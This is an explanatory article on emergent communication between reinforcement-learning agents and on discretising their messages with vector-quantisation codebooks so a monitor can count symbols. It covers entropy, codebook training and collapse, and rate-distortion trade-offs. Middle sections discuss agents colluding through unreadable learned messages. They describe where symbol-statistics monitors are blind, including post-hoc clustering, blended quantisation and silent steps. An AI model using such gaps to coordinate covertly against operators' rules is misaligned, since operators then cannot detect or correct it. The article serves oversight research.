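# Turning agents' messages into a finite set of symbols: what it lets a monitor measure and what information it loses

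## Background: agents that invent their own messages, and what an observer sees

Emergent communication is communication between artificial agents in which nobody fixes the meaning of the messages in advance. The agents are computer programs, usually neural networks, that train together on a task and can send each other messages as they work. At first the messages mean nothing. When some way of sending and responding to them happens to raise the agents' reward, training strengthens it, and with enough practice the agents develop a working code.

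In many of these systems, a message is a vector, a list of real numbers that one network produces and another takes as input. Someone who records the traffic gets a table of decimals. To make this record easier to analyze, the system can allow only a finite set of messages. It keeps a list of vectors, called the codebook, and replaces each vector the sender produces with the nearest entry. It then transmits that entry's number, called its symbol. An observer can count the symbols and look for odd changes from week to week. But the replacement discards some of the information in the original vector, which the receiver may have needed.

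### A speaker, a listener and one reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, giving it a numerical score for how well things went, and shifting it towards actions that scored higher. In the cooperative multi-agent version, several programs act in the same environment and receive the same score. Usually each sees only part of the situation. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that cannot see around a corner; a second car with a better view could warn it.

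*Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines the setting formally. At time t the environment is in state s. Each agent i receives an observation that depends on s and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and all the agents' actions, and the team receives a single reward r_t. The agents are trained to maximise the expected return, r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Each agent also sends a message, which becomes part of the other agents' input. In most formulations the message does not directly affect the environment or the reward, so it raises the return only if it leads a receiver to act better.

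The running example is a task from Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. Three landmarks of different colours stand on a plane, and one of them is the target. The speaker sees the target's colour. The listener sees the landmarks' positions and colours, but not which one is the target. At every step the speaker sends a message and the listener moves, and both get a higher reward the closer the listener is to the target. A later version in *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) has five landmarks and a speaker that cannot move. Another, in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), gives the speaker three possible messages and the listener five moves.

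With three colours and three messages, there are six ways to give each colour its own message, and all six earn the agents the same reward. Which one they end up using depends on chance during training. Even an observer who knows the task has to watch the agents to learn which message means red.

Getting agents to settle on any pairing is hard. Lowe and colleagues first tried a standard algorithm, DDPG, in which each agent learns separately. After 25,000 episodes, the listener reached the target 32.0% of the time, about what it would get by choosing a landmark at random. The speaker repeated one utterance whatever the colour, and the listener ignored it and walked to the middle of the landmarks. They hypothesise that this happened because the learning signal is inconsistent. A speaker that sends the right symbol still loses reward if the listener walks the wrong way. Their own method gives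 each agent a critic during training, an extra network that estimates how good a situation is and has access to what all the agents observe and do. After training, the agents act without the critics, using only their own observations. With this method, the listener reached the target 84.0% of the time.

So agents can have a channel without communicating over it. Researchers distinguish two conditions, which Li and colleagues also measure. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend in some way on what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does. Neither condition held for the failed speaker, although it sent a message at every step.

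The modern form of this research dates to 2016, when Foerster, Assael and colleagues introduced two methods, RIAL and DIAL, in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Under RIAL, an agent chooses a message the way it chooses a move, by estimating the reward that will follow. DIAL lets agents send real-valued messages during training, so that the receiver's error can flow back into the sender's network and correct the message. After training, the system converts each value to 0 or 1. One test was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a light bulb on or off, and go free if one of them correctly announces that everybody has been there. For three prisoners, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes of a DIAL solution and wrote out the whole protocol as a decision tree, helped by the one-bit channel and the small task. From the third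 day on, the bulb recorded whether one or two prisoners had already visited. Research has since branched in many directions, and *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), which compares 29 publications, finds no method that is best for every problem.

### What an observer can do with a vector, and with a symbol

*A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) records that RIAL and DIAL used a discrete channel, while CommNet, another 2016 system, sent continuous vectors. Much of the work that followed also used continuous messages, partly because the error signal that trains the sender cannot flow backwards through a hard choice between symbols. Li and colleagues write that continuous messages have great representational capacity "at the expense of interpretability".

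Suppose the speaker sends 64 real numbers to name one of three colours. Stored at the usual 32 bits each, the numbers take up 2,048 bits, but naming the colour needs fewer than two. An observer can't tell from the format whether the remaining bits are redundant, left over from training, or used by the listener.

The observer can easily log every vector and measure the distance between any two. The observer can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes a vector as input and predicts some property, such as the target's colour. If the probe does well on new data, the vectors contain that property in a form the probe can detect. But a probe covers only the property its maker chose to test for, and training it requires labelled examples.

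Two message vectors will almost never match in all 64 coordinates, so an observer must decide which vectors to treat as the same before counting how often the speaker sent a given message. A crude grid does not solve this problem, because splitting each coordinate into just "high" and "low" gives 2^64 cells, about 18 billion billion, and nearly all of them would be empty in any realistic log.

If the speaker instead picks from eight symbols, ten thousand messages reduce to eight counts. Without knowing what any symbol means, the observer can make a small table of how often each symbol is used for each target colour, or compare the counts with those from an earlier stage of training.

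A discrete channel is only this convenient when the list of symbols is short. With billions of possible symbols, an observer is hardly better off than with vectors. Li and colleagues tried one-hot messages, in which b positions give b possible symbols, and bit-strings, in which b positions give 2^b. Their largest bit-strings, at 32 bits, allow about four billion different messages, which they compare with the 20,000 or so words that an average native speaker of English knows.

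### Entropy and mutual information

Two quantities from information theory do most of the work once there are symbols to count. Entropy measures how unpredictable a symbol is. Roughly, it is the average number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser would need to find out which symbol the speaker sent. If the speaker sends symbol m with probability p(m), then

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

and the unit is the bit. A speaker that uses three symbols equally often has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The failed speaker above, repeating one utterance for ever, has an entropy of zero. With K symbols the entropy can never exceed log₂ K.

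Mutual information measures how much one thing tells about another. For a target colour T and a symbol M it is the uncertainty about the colour before seeing the symbol, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(T;M) = H(T) − H(T|M).

Suppose a speaker sees one of three equally likely colours and sends symbol 1 for red and symbol 2 for green or blue. Before the message, the uncertainty about the colour is 1.58 bits. Symbol 1 removes all of it. Symbol 2, which the speaker sends two times in three, leaves one bit. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.67 bits, and the mutual information between symbol and colour is about 0.92 bits. A code with a different symbol for each colour would reach 1.58 bits. If the speaker instead picked among three symbols uniformly at random, its messages would also have an entropy of 1.58 bits, but their mutual information with the colour would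 be zero.

The mutual information between a symbol and anything else cannot exceed the symbol's entropy, which is at most log₂ K: I(T;M) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ K. *Beyond Tokens* (Yingzhuo Liu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents that pass each other internal vectors instead of text, applies the same inequality to a single token of ordinary text and gets an upper limit of roughly 15 to 17 bits. A monitor can estimate entropy from the symbols alone, but to estimate mutual information it also needs a record of what the symbols might relate to, such as the colour the speaker saw or the move the listener made.

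Entropy and mutual information both have versions for vectors, but the vector version of entropy depends on the scale of the numbers. Doubling all 64 coordinates raises it by 64 bits, although a listener can undo the doubling and learns nothing new. Mutual information doesn't depend on scale, but estimating it from a finite log of 64-dimensional vectors requires a model of how the vectors are distributed, and the model's accuracy limits the accuracy of the estimate.

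### When coordination counts as collusion

The safety worry is that agents might coordinate against their designers' interests through messages that no one can read. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists learned symbols with no predefined meaning among the ways AI systems could communicate secretly, along with steganography, which means hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. It also notes that many safety proposals have one AI system check or oppose another, and so depend on the two not cooperating.

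Training can produce messages that an eavesdropper fails to read. In another of the tasks that Lowe and colleagues built, Alice sends a message to Bob, with whom she shares a random key, and a third agent, Eve, listens in and tries to reconstruct the message. With their method, Alice learned an encoding that kept Eve's reconstructions close to chance. But Alice and Bob lost reward whenever Eve did well, so the experimenters were rewarding secrecy. The speaker with the coloured landmarks had no such incentive, yet its messages are also unreadable at first sight, so an unreadable message is weak evidence of anything sinister. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) describes emergent protocols in general as brittle and hard to interpret, which makes them difficult to debug or trust.

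Collusion has no agreed definition. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, in economics and law it generally means secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and it is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they do not. For AI systems, the same work uses the term more broadly to mean unwanted cooperation. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secretive cooperation that departs from the rules the system's designer intended.

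In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) review earlier definitions of collusion and drop the parts that are hard to establish for a machine, such as whether the agents intended anything or had a coherent notion of their own benefit. They require that the members of a group communicated, directly or through others, and that each then took an action that the system's operator considers harmful. Ideally they would also require that the harm would not have happened without the messages, but testing this requires rerunning events with a message removed, which is often impossible outside a simulation. They therefore accept a correlation between the messages and the actions.

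Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, measure collusion by the harm it does. Let F be the objective the team is supposed to maximise. A group of agents is Δ-collusive if its choices leave F at least Δ below what the team achieves in normal operation. Read literally, this definition includes groups that lower F by honest mistake, but the surrounding text also requires coordination. Their experiments with language-model agents suggest that messages alone are misleading too, because some groups planned in writing to collude and then often chose innocent actions.

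As a working definition based on what these accounts share, two or more agents collude when they communicate and, as a result, act against interests or rules that the operator has set. Successful cooperation meets only the first part of this definition. Suppose the listener is a warehouse robot, and the operator has reserved one aisle for a third robot. A speaker that guides the listener around the aisle is doing its job. If it guides the listener through the aisle, and the pair scores higher while the third robot waits, the two are colluding. In both cases the messages depend on what the speaker sees and the listener's moves depend on the messages, and the mutual information could be identical. To identify the harm, a monitor needs to know the agents' actions and the operator's rules, and a monitor that reads only symbol statistics has access to neither.

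### The codebook as a monitoring device

Liu (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, proposes putting a codebook between agents to aid oversight. Vector quantisation replaces every message with the nearest codebook entry, and a monitor tracks the statistics of the resulting symbols without trying to translate them. Liu accepts that this compression loses information, and argues that agents should communicate as a committee votes, where agreeing on a category of action is enough. By the same reasoning, the scheme suits tasks such as choosing a route or setting a price. Liu leaves out tasks that need a rich continuous signal, such as several robots handling an object together.

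A small codebook limits how much information agents can pass to each other, whatever the symbols mean. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) more generally recommends restricting message formats to what the task needs, so that agents have less room for covert coordination. But even three symbols are enough to guide a listener to any of three landmarks, including one that the operator has put off limits. The codebook also makes the remaining messages countable, which a statistical monitor depends on.

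Researchers first made messages discrete for reasons other than monitoring. Foerster and colleagues worked with a channel of limited bandwidth and were curious why human language uses discrete units. Vanneste and colleagues want smaller messages. The codebook that Liu monitors comes from an earlier paper, *AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025), which introduced it to help agents start communicating without extra training incentives, although that paper also supplied tools for tracking which symbols go with which actions. A code can save bandwidth or get communication started even if one symbol covers several situations or changes its meaning halfway through training. An auditor would want to exclude both problems, and has to check for them separately.

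## How a codebook turns a continuous message into a symbol

Vector quantisation began as a way to compress signals. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) adapted it to neural networks that handle images, speech and video. Its system, the VQ-VAE, has an encoder network that turns an image into vectors, a codebook whose entries replace those vectors, and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the replacements. In a channel between agents, the sender's network acts as the encoder and the receiver's network as the decoder.

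### From vector to index and back

A message passes through the codebook in four steps:

1. The sender's network turns what the agent observes into a vector z.
2. The system measures the distance from z to each of the K codebook vectors e₁, …, e_K and finds the nearest one: k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖.
3. The sender transmits the index k, which is the symbol.
4. The receiver looks up entry k in its own copy of the codebook and feeds the vector e_k into its network.

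Take a codebook of four vectors, one at each corner of a unit square, and suppose the speaker's network produces z = (0.8, 0.3).

| Symbol | Codebook vector | Distance from (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | √0.73 ≈ 0.85 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | √0.13 ≈ 0.36 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | √1.13 ≈ 1.06 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | √0.53 ≈ 0.73 |

The speaker sends symbol 2, and the listener's network gets (1, 0). The remainder, z − e₂ = (−0.2, 0.3), is not sent. The listener would get the same input if the speaker's vector were (0.9, 0.1) or (0.6, 0.45) instead of (0.8, 0.3), because every vector in the bottom right quarter of the square gives symbol 2. Each codebook entry has a region of vectors that give its symbol, and together the four regions cover the plane.

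*Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses this procedure for agents that cooperate over a low-bandwidth channel. Its codebook has 16 vectors of 64 numbers each, so sending an index takes four bits, compared with 2,048 for a full vector. Every agent has to store the codebook, which is about 4 kilobytes.

### Training across a jump

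After a trial, the software training the agents' neural networks computes a loss, a number that is lower the better the agents did. It then computes a gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each number in the networks were slightly different, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient computation runs backwards, from the receiver's action through the message into the sender's network.

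The nearest-neighbour step breaks this chain. If the speaker's output moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.3), the listener still gets (1, 0) and the loss stays the same, so the gradient is zero. At the border between two regions, the listener's input jumps, so the gradient doesn't exist. In both cases, the speaker gets no information about what to change.

The usual way round this is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Going forwards, the system does the real lookup. Going backwards, the software pretends that the lookup passed z along unchanged, and copies the gradient from the listener's input straight to the speaker's output. In code, the listener's input becomes

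z + sg(e_k − z),

where sg, short for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. The two z's cancel, so the listener gets e_k, but the gradient still flows into the first z.

Suppose the gradient at the listener's input is (0, −1), so raising the second coordinate would lower the loss. The software copies this gradient to the speaker. If we assume the software can move the speaker's output directly, a step size of 0.3 moves it from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.6). The nearest entry is now (1, 1), so the speaker will send symbol 4 the next time it is in the same situation.

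That correction was partly a guess, because the software computed the gradient at (1, 0), applied it at (0.8, 0.3), and never checked whether the listener would do better with (1, 1). Bengio and colleagues call the estimator clearly biased. They write that it has the right sign with a single layer of neurons, but that this is not guaranteed through more layers. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) also describes it as biased but finds it effective. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* that if the loss is smooth and z is close to e_k, the squared error in the gradient is at most proportional to the squared distance between them. A codebook that fits the sender's vectors closely therefore also gives the sender more accurate corrections.

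### How the codebook itself learns

Because the copied gradient bypasses the codebook, the task gives no signal about where the entries should be. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss:

L = L_task + ‖sg(z) − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg(e_k)‖².

L_task is the ordinary loss. It measures how badly the decoder rebuilt the image in the VQ-VAE, or how badly the agents did at their task.

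The middle term, the codebook loss, holds z fixed and pulls the chosen entry towards it. In the example, the loss equals 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, and a step of size 0.1 moves entry 2 from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06).

The last term, the commitment loss, instead holds the entry fixed and pulls the sender's output towards it. Without this term, the sender's vectors can keep growing if the entries change too slowly to keep up. The weight β sets the strength of the pull. Van den Oord and colleagues used 0.25 and found that results barely changed for values between 0.1 and 2. With β = 0.25 and the same step size, this term moves the sender's output from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.285).

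The codebook loss has a common substitute. If the system could see all the vectors that belong to an entry at once, the best place for that entry would be their average, which is also the update in k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. During training it sees only a small batch at a time, so it keeps running totals. For each entry i, let n_i be the number of vectors in the batch that are nearest to it and s_i their sum. Then

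N_i ← γN_i + (1 − γ)n_i,  m_i ← γm_i + (1 − γ)s_i,  e_i = m_i / N_i,

with γ usually 0.99. Suppose entry 2 has N = 10 and m = (10, 0), and a batch brings ten vectors that average (0.8, 0.3). The new entry is (0.998, 0.003), one hundredth of the way to the batch average. An entry that gets no vectors doesn't move at all, because N_i and m_i shrink by the same factor.

This moving average replaces only the codebook loss, so the sender still needs the commitment loss. Farooq and Iqbal list the moving average and both losses, although either the moving average or the codebook loss would be enough to update the codebook entries.

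### Codebook collapse

Both update rules move only the entries that the system chooses. An entry that no vector lands near stays where it is, perhaps for the rest of training. If this happens to most entries, the codebook has collapsed. In the square example, a speaker whose outputs all fall close to (0.8, 0.3) uses symbol 2 every time, and the other three entries go unused.

An entry can be dead from the start. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) notes that the nearest-neighbour step doesn't ensure that every region receives a vector, so both gradient updates and k-means-style updates are sensitive to where the entries begin. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) explains how an entry can also die after a good start. Suppose every entry begins at the average of its vectors, and the first batch contains only situations that lead to symbol 2. The correction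 changes the sender's network, which also shifts its output in other situations. A vector that used to land near entry 4 may now land near entry 2. Entry 4 didn't move with it, because no vector in the batch was assigned to entry 4, and it may never be used again.

Larger batches should help keep codebook entries in use, since they update more entries at each step. Lu and colleagues got better images with larger batches, but they didn't measure how many entries stayed in use in that experiment. Both papers study images, and agents that learn together may well have more drift, because each one also has to adapt to changes in its partner.

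The simplest measure of usage is the share of entries that the system chooses at least once in a sample, but this ignores how often each entry is chosen. If a speaker uses symbol 2 for 97% of its messages and each of the other three for 1%, the usage is 100%. Perplexity takes these frequencies into account. It is 2 to the power of the entropy, which gives the number of equally common symbols that would have the same entropy. For this speaker it is about 1.2. Farooq and Iqbal report an entropy of 3.1 bits out of a possible 4, or a perplexity of about 8.6 for 16 symbols. Fewer than 5% of their entries were dead. One dead entry out of 16 would be 6.25%, so usually none was, and the low perplexity came from uneven use.

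Collapse can be severe in large codebooks. Fang and colleagues compared several methods using the same image encoder and a codebook of 65,536 entries. Plain vector quantisation used only 0.2% of the entries, or about 130. The version with moving averages used 65.5%, and two recent methods that match the spread of the entries to the spread of the vectors used more than 99%. But a method can use every entry and still fit the vectors poorly. One method based on rounding used them all, yet had a larger average error than the moving-average version, which left about a third unused.

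Researchers have several kinds of repair:

- **Resetting.** *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) counts how often the system has recently chosen each entry, and moves rarely used ones to an average of recent encoder outputs.
- **Moving unchosen entries too.** One method of Lu and colleagues pulls every entry towards the current vector, with a strength that falls off quickly with distance. Another passes the whole codebook through a small network, so that one correction shifts all the entries.
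- **Fewer dimensions.** In tests by Lu and colleagues, a common variant called VQGAN-FC used 3% of 1,024 entries when the vectors had 64 coordinates, and all of them when the vectors had three.
- **Freezing the encoder.** *NSVQ* (2026) trains the encoder and codebook together at first and then freezes the encoder, which stops the drift.

These repairs come from image models, where using more symbols usually gives a better picture. But a speaker that only has to name one of three colours needs just three symbols, so if its codebook has eight entries, five dead ones may be harmless. The failed speaker in Lowe and colleagues' study, which produced only one utterance, would look in a usage table like a case of codebook collapse, although it had no learned codebook.

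Resetting also complicates logging. If the system moves entry 7 to a different region halfway through training, symbol 7 represents different messages before and after the reset. The log has to include when resets happened, or its counts will mix the two.

### Other ways to make messages discrete

A sender can also choose a symbol without any codebook vectors. Its network produces a probability π_i for each of K symbols and draws one of them at random. One way to draw is to add a random number g_i from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log π_i, and take the symbol with the highest total. Taking the highest blocks the gradient just as the nearest-neighbour search does. The Gumbel-softmax method therefore sends a smooth version during training:

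y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ).

The result is K positive numbers that add up to 1. When the temperature τ is low, nearly all the weight is on one symbol, so the message is close to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. When τ is high, the weight is spread across the symbols.

During training, the receiver gets decimals, which can carry more information than the name of a symbol. Van den Oord and colleagues had this problem with a related method that starts with soft vector quantisation and gradually hardens it. When they trained from scratch, the decoder always learned to undo the softening, so that "no actual quantisation took place". The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax avoids this by sending a true one-hot message and using the smooth formula only to compute the gradient.

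Bit strings offer more messages for the same number of outputs. For each bit, the sender's network produces a real number x, and the system sends 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Vanneste and colleagues compare several ways to train such a channel. DIAL's method sends σ(x + n) during training, where n is random noise and σ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1. The noise scrambles the message when x is close to zero but hardly matters when x is far from zero, so the sender learns to produce large positive or negative values that survive the later conversion to bits. A plain straight-through estimator sends actual bits from the first episode. Vanneste and colleagues propose a combination that adds the noise, sends an actual bit, and uses the slope of σ for the gradient.

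Rounding is simpler still. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2022) scales every coordinate of the message to between 0 and 1 and rounds it to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With a spacing of 0.1, for instance, 0.83 becomes 0.8. If it also rounds during training, it uses the straight-through estimator.

| Method | Possible messages | What the receiver gets during training |
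|---|---|---|
| Vector quantisation, straight-through | K | A codebook vector |
| Gumbel-softmax | K | K decimals that add up to 1 |
| Gumbel-softmax, straight-through | K | A one-hot message |
| b bits, with DIAL's noise | 2^b | b decimals between 0 and 1 |
| b bits, straight-through | 2^b | b bits |
| n coordinates, a levels each | aⁿ | Rounded or unrounded coordinates |

Rounding is a special case of vector quantisation, as Fang and colleagues note, with the codebook vectors fixed to a grid. For example, if the codebook vectors are the four corners of the unit square, rounding each coordinate of (0.8, 0.3) to 0 or 1 gives the nearest corner, (1, 0). A learned codebook doesn't have to follow a grid. If the speaker's vectors all lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) go unused, whereas a learned codebook could spread all four entries along the diagonal.

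The middle column of the table matters most for a monitor. In their main tests, Carmeli and colleagues used messages of 100 coordinates with ten levels each, which allows 10^100 different messages. In one game the sender described 1,000 test objects with 1,000 different messages, so a tally of whole messages would count each one only once. Although the messages are discrete, an observer would have to count coordinate by coordinate and could miss patterns that span several coordinates. One-hot symbols have the opposite limitation, because they allow too few messages. With an alphabet of 100 and one symbol per message, a Gumbel-softmax sender could distinguish at most 1% of the 10,000 objects in the full set.

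### Building the code in self-play

When one agent sends another only an index, the receiver's gradient may not be able to reach the sender. A system can train the two agents as if they were one network, as DIAL does, or it can train them using only the reward. In *VQEL* (Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an agent first develops a code by itself.

The agent plays a guessing game in which a sender describes an object and a receiver has to identify it. In self-play, the agent fills both roles. Its network turns the object into a vector, then uses that vector to choose four symbols in sequence from a codebook of ten, feeding each chosen codebook vector back in before choosing the next. Another part of the same agent reads the four codebook vectors and tries to pick the right object out of 32. Because sender and receiver are the same agent, the straight-through estimator can carry gradients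 from the receiver's guess back to the sender. Training updates the codebook with moving averages and resets stale entries.

The agent then meets a partner and sends only the indices. The partner has its own table of vectors for the ten symbols, which it learns from scratch or from its own self-play, so two symbols that are neighbours in the sender's codebook need not be neighbours for the receiver. Improving the sender now falls to REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes messages more or less likely according to how well things went afterwards. It needs some variation to learn from, so the sender draws its symbols at random, with nearer entries more likely:

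P(k) ∝ exp(−‖z − e_k‖² / τ).

For the message (0.8, 0.3) in the unit square and τ = 0.2, the speaker sends symbol 2 about 84% of the time, symbol 4 about 11%, symbol 1 about 4% and symbol 3 less than 1%. Some of the variation in a log from this stage of training is therefore unrelated to what the speaker saw.

Several tests suggest that the gain comes from the sender starting with a finished codebook. Without self-play, accuracy on the hardest dataset fell from 86% to 28%. Self-play gave no benefit when only the receiver did it, because the sender still had to build the codebook that the pair would use. It didn't help a Gumbel-softmax sender either. The main results use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Ordinary distance gave somewhat lower accuracy.

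Samiei and Soleymani Baghshah also tried freezing the sender after self-play, which lowered accuracy only slightly. Freezing the sender helps an observer because the same object then produces the same symbols for the rest of training, and only the receiver's response can change.

### Codebooks of varying size

A fixed codebook provides the same number of symbols for simple and complicated situations. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (Liu, Lamb and colleagues, 2022) lets that number vary. Each quantiser cuts a vector into G segments and quantises each segment with a codebook of L entries, which gives L^G possible messages. The system has a pool of quantisers with G equal to 1, 2 or 4 and L equal to 16, 64 or 256, so the smallest allows 16 messages and the largest about 4.3 billion. A small network picks a quantiser for each vector, and a penalty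 proportional to G ln L favours smaller quantisers.

An observer of such a channel has to log which quantiser the system picked, because each quantiser has its own codebook and symbol 5 in one is unrelated to symbol 5 in another. The choice of quantiser can also carry information. In some tasks, Liu and colleagues added an option to leave the vector continuous because it improved performance. This option carried a high penalty, but the observer had no symbol to count whenever the system used it.

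### Symbols in the channel and labels on a log

An observer could also let the agents exchange continuous vectors and run k-means on the log afterwards. This assigns each vector a cluster number, which the observer can count like a symbol. It doesn't disturb the agents, and the observer can repeat it with more or fewer clusters.

When messages are clustered only for the log, the listener still receives the full vectors. Suppose the cluster centers are the corners of the unit square, and the speaker sometimes sends (0.8, 0.3) and sometimes (0.8, 0.1). Both vectors are closest to (1, 0), so the log records symbol 2 each time, but the listener may have learned to go left when the second number is 0.3 and right when it is 0.1. If the codebook is in the channel, the listener receives (1, 0) both times and can act differently only if something else it sees or remembers has changed.

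If messages pass through a codebook with K entries, each message can have at most K different effects on the listener in any given situation. Clustering logged messages doesn't impose this limit, however fine the clusters, because the listener still receives the detail that the clusters omit. Agents can still convey a lot through a codebook by exchanging many messages, since the limit applies to each message.

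A codebook can be added after training. An operator could cluster the logged vectors of a finished system and then install the clusters in the live channel, which would limit the agents from then on. A receiver trained on full vectors may do worse with the replacements. Carmeli and colleagues found almost no loss when they rounded messages only after training, but their messages had up to 100 coordinates, and a codebook of 16 entries is much coarser. Lu and colleagues similarly ask why image models shouldn't be trained with an ordinary encoder and decoder, with k-means applied at the end. This would take less computing, and they know of no study that explains why quantising during training should work better.

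An auditor also has to check where in the channel the quantiser is. In the multi-agent experiments of Liu and colleagues, every agent broadcasts a continuous vector. Each receiver blends the vectors from its teammates into one, and the system then quantises the blend. The receiver ends up with a discrete symbol, but that symbol represents all its teammates' messages combined, so a log of these symbols doesn't show which agent sent what.

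An agent can also communicate by sending nothing. Farooq and Iqbal's agents have a gate that opens or closes the channel at each step, depending on what the agent sees and on recent messages. If the receiver can tell when no message was sent, a sender with 16 symbols has 17 options at each step, so a complete log has to include the silent steps.

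## What information is lost: bits, distortion and decisions

A codebook loses information when the speaker has more distinct things to report than the codebook has entries. Three quantities describe the loss. The rate is the number of bits a message can carry. Distortion is the average error between the speaker's vector and the codebook entry that replaces it. The return gap is the reward the agents lose because the listener acts on a symbol instead of everything the speaker knows. The return gap can be large even when distortion is low, because a codebook can match the speaker's vectors closely and still drop a detail the listener needed.

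### Rate

A message of L symbols from a codebook of K entries can take K^L values, so it carries at most L log₂ K bits. One symbol from a codebook of four carries at most 2 bits, and one from a codebook of 16 carries at most 4. Two symbols from a codebook of 32 allow 1,024 different messages, so they carry at most 10 bits.

Agents often send less information than the maximum rate allows, because they use some symbols more than others, which lowers the entropy. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) compares systems by their maximum rate. Comparing them by entropy would make a collapsed codebook look efficient. The maximum is also safer for an auditor to use, because it remains an upper limit whatever the agents learn later, while the entropy can rise as training continues.

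The listener cannot restore what the symbol left out. If symbol 2 stands for both green and blue, a larger network or more computing time won't help the listener tell them apart. The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let S be what the speaker sees, M the message, and X anything the listener computes from M alone. Then

I(S;X) ≤ I(S;M).

The pair (M, X) contains exactly as much information about S as M does, because X depends on S only through M. The pair also contains at least as much information about S as X alone, so X cannot contain more information about S than M does. The listener may still work out the colour from something it sees or from a later message, but both are sources of new information.

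### Distortion

The usual measure of distortion for vectors is the average squared distance, D = E‖z − e_k‖². Rate and distortion trade off against each other. For any source of vectors Z, the rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits that can achieve a given error:

R(D) = min I(Z;Ẑ), over all replacements Ẑ with E‖Z − Ẑ‖² ≤ D.

A codebook of K entries can only reach distortion D if log₂ K is at least R(D).

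As K grows, the error falls more slowly in higher dimensions. For a single number spread evenly between 0 and 1, K evenly spaced entries give an average squared error of 1/(12K²), so doubling the codebook cuts the error to a quarter. With d such numbers, a grid of K entries has only K^(1/d) levels for each number, and the error is (d/12)·K^(−2/d). The table compares this error with that of a single entry in the middle.

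| Dimensions | Error left with 16 entries | Error left with 256 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 25% | 6.25% |

A small codebook reduces squared error very little in 64 dimensions. If the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, rate-distortion theory shows that 16 entries leave at least 92% of the squared error, however they are placed. Halving the error would take 32 bits, or about four billion entries.

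Small codebooks can still work because a trained speaker's vectors don't have to vary in all 64 directions. A speaker that only has to name one of three colours might produce three tight clusters, and three codebook entries would then reproduce its vectors almost perfectly.

### The return gap

Suppose a speaker's vector has two coordinates. The first is the speaker's battery charge, which can be anything from 0 to 10. The second is 0 if the target is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The listener only needs to know which side to go to, and the codebook has two entries. Here are two ways to place them:

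| Codebook entries | Rate | Distortion | Listener picks the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) and (7.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 2.33 | 50% |
| (5, 0) and (5, 1) | 1 bit | 8.33 | 100% |

The first codebook encodes whether the battery is more than half full. It has about a quarter of the second codebook's distortion, but it is useless to the listener. The second reproduces the vectors badly but does not reduce the reward. A codebook trained only to reduce distortion would end up like the first.

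The result depends on the scale of the coordinates. If the speaker's network output 20 for "right" instead of 1, the second codebook would also have the lower distortion. This is one reason to train the speaker through the codebook, using the straight-through estimator. Training on the task loss can enlarge the differences that matter, which makes the nearest-neighbour step more likely to keep them.

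Chauhan and Bera prove a general version of this point for agents with a limited communication rate. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the receiver's usual choice. They show that the best message depends on the sender's observation only through what that observation implies about the advantages of the receiver's actions. If an optimal message also revealed something else, the sender could replace that extra part with random noise, drawn so that the receiver faces the same odds as before. The reward would stay the same and the message would carry less information, so the original message would not have been the best use of the rate.

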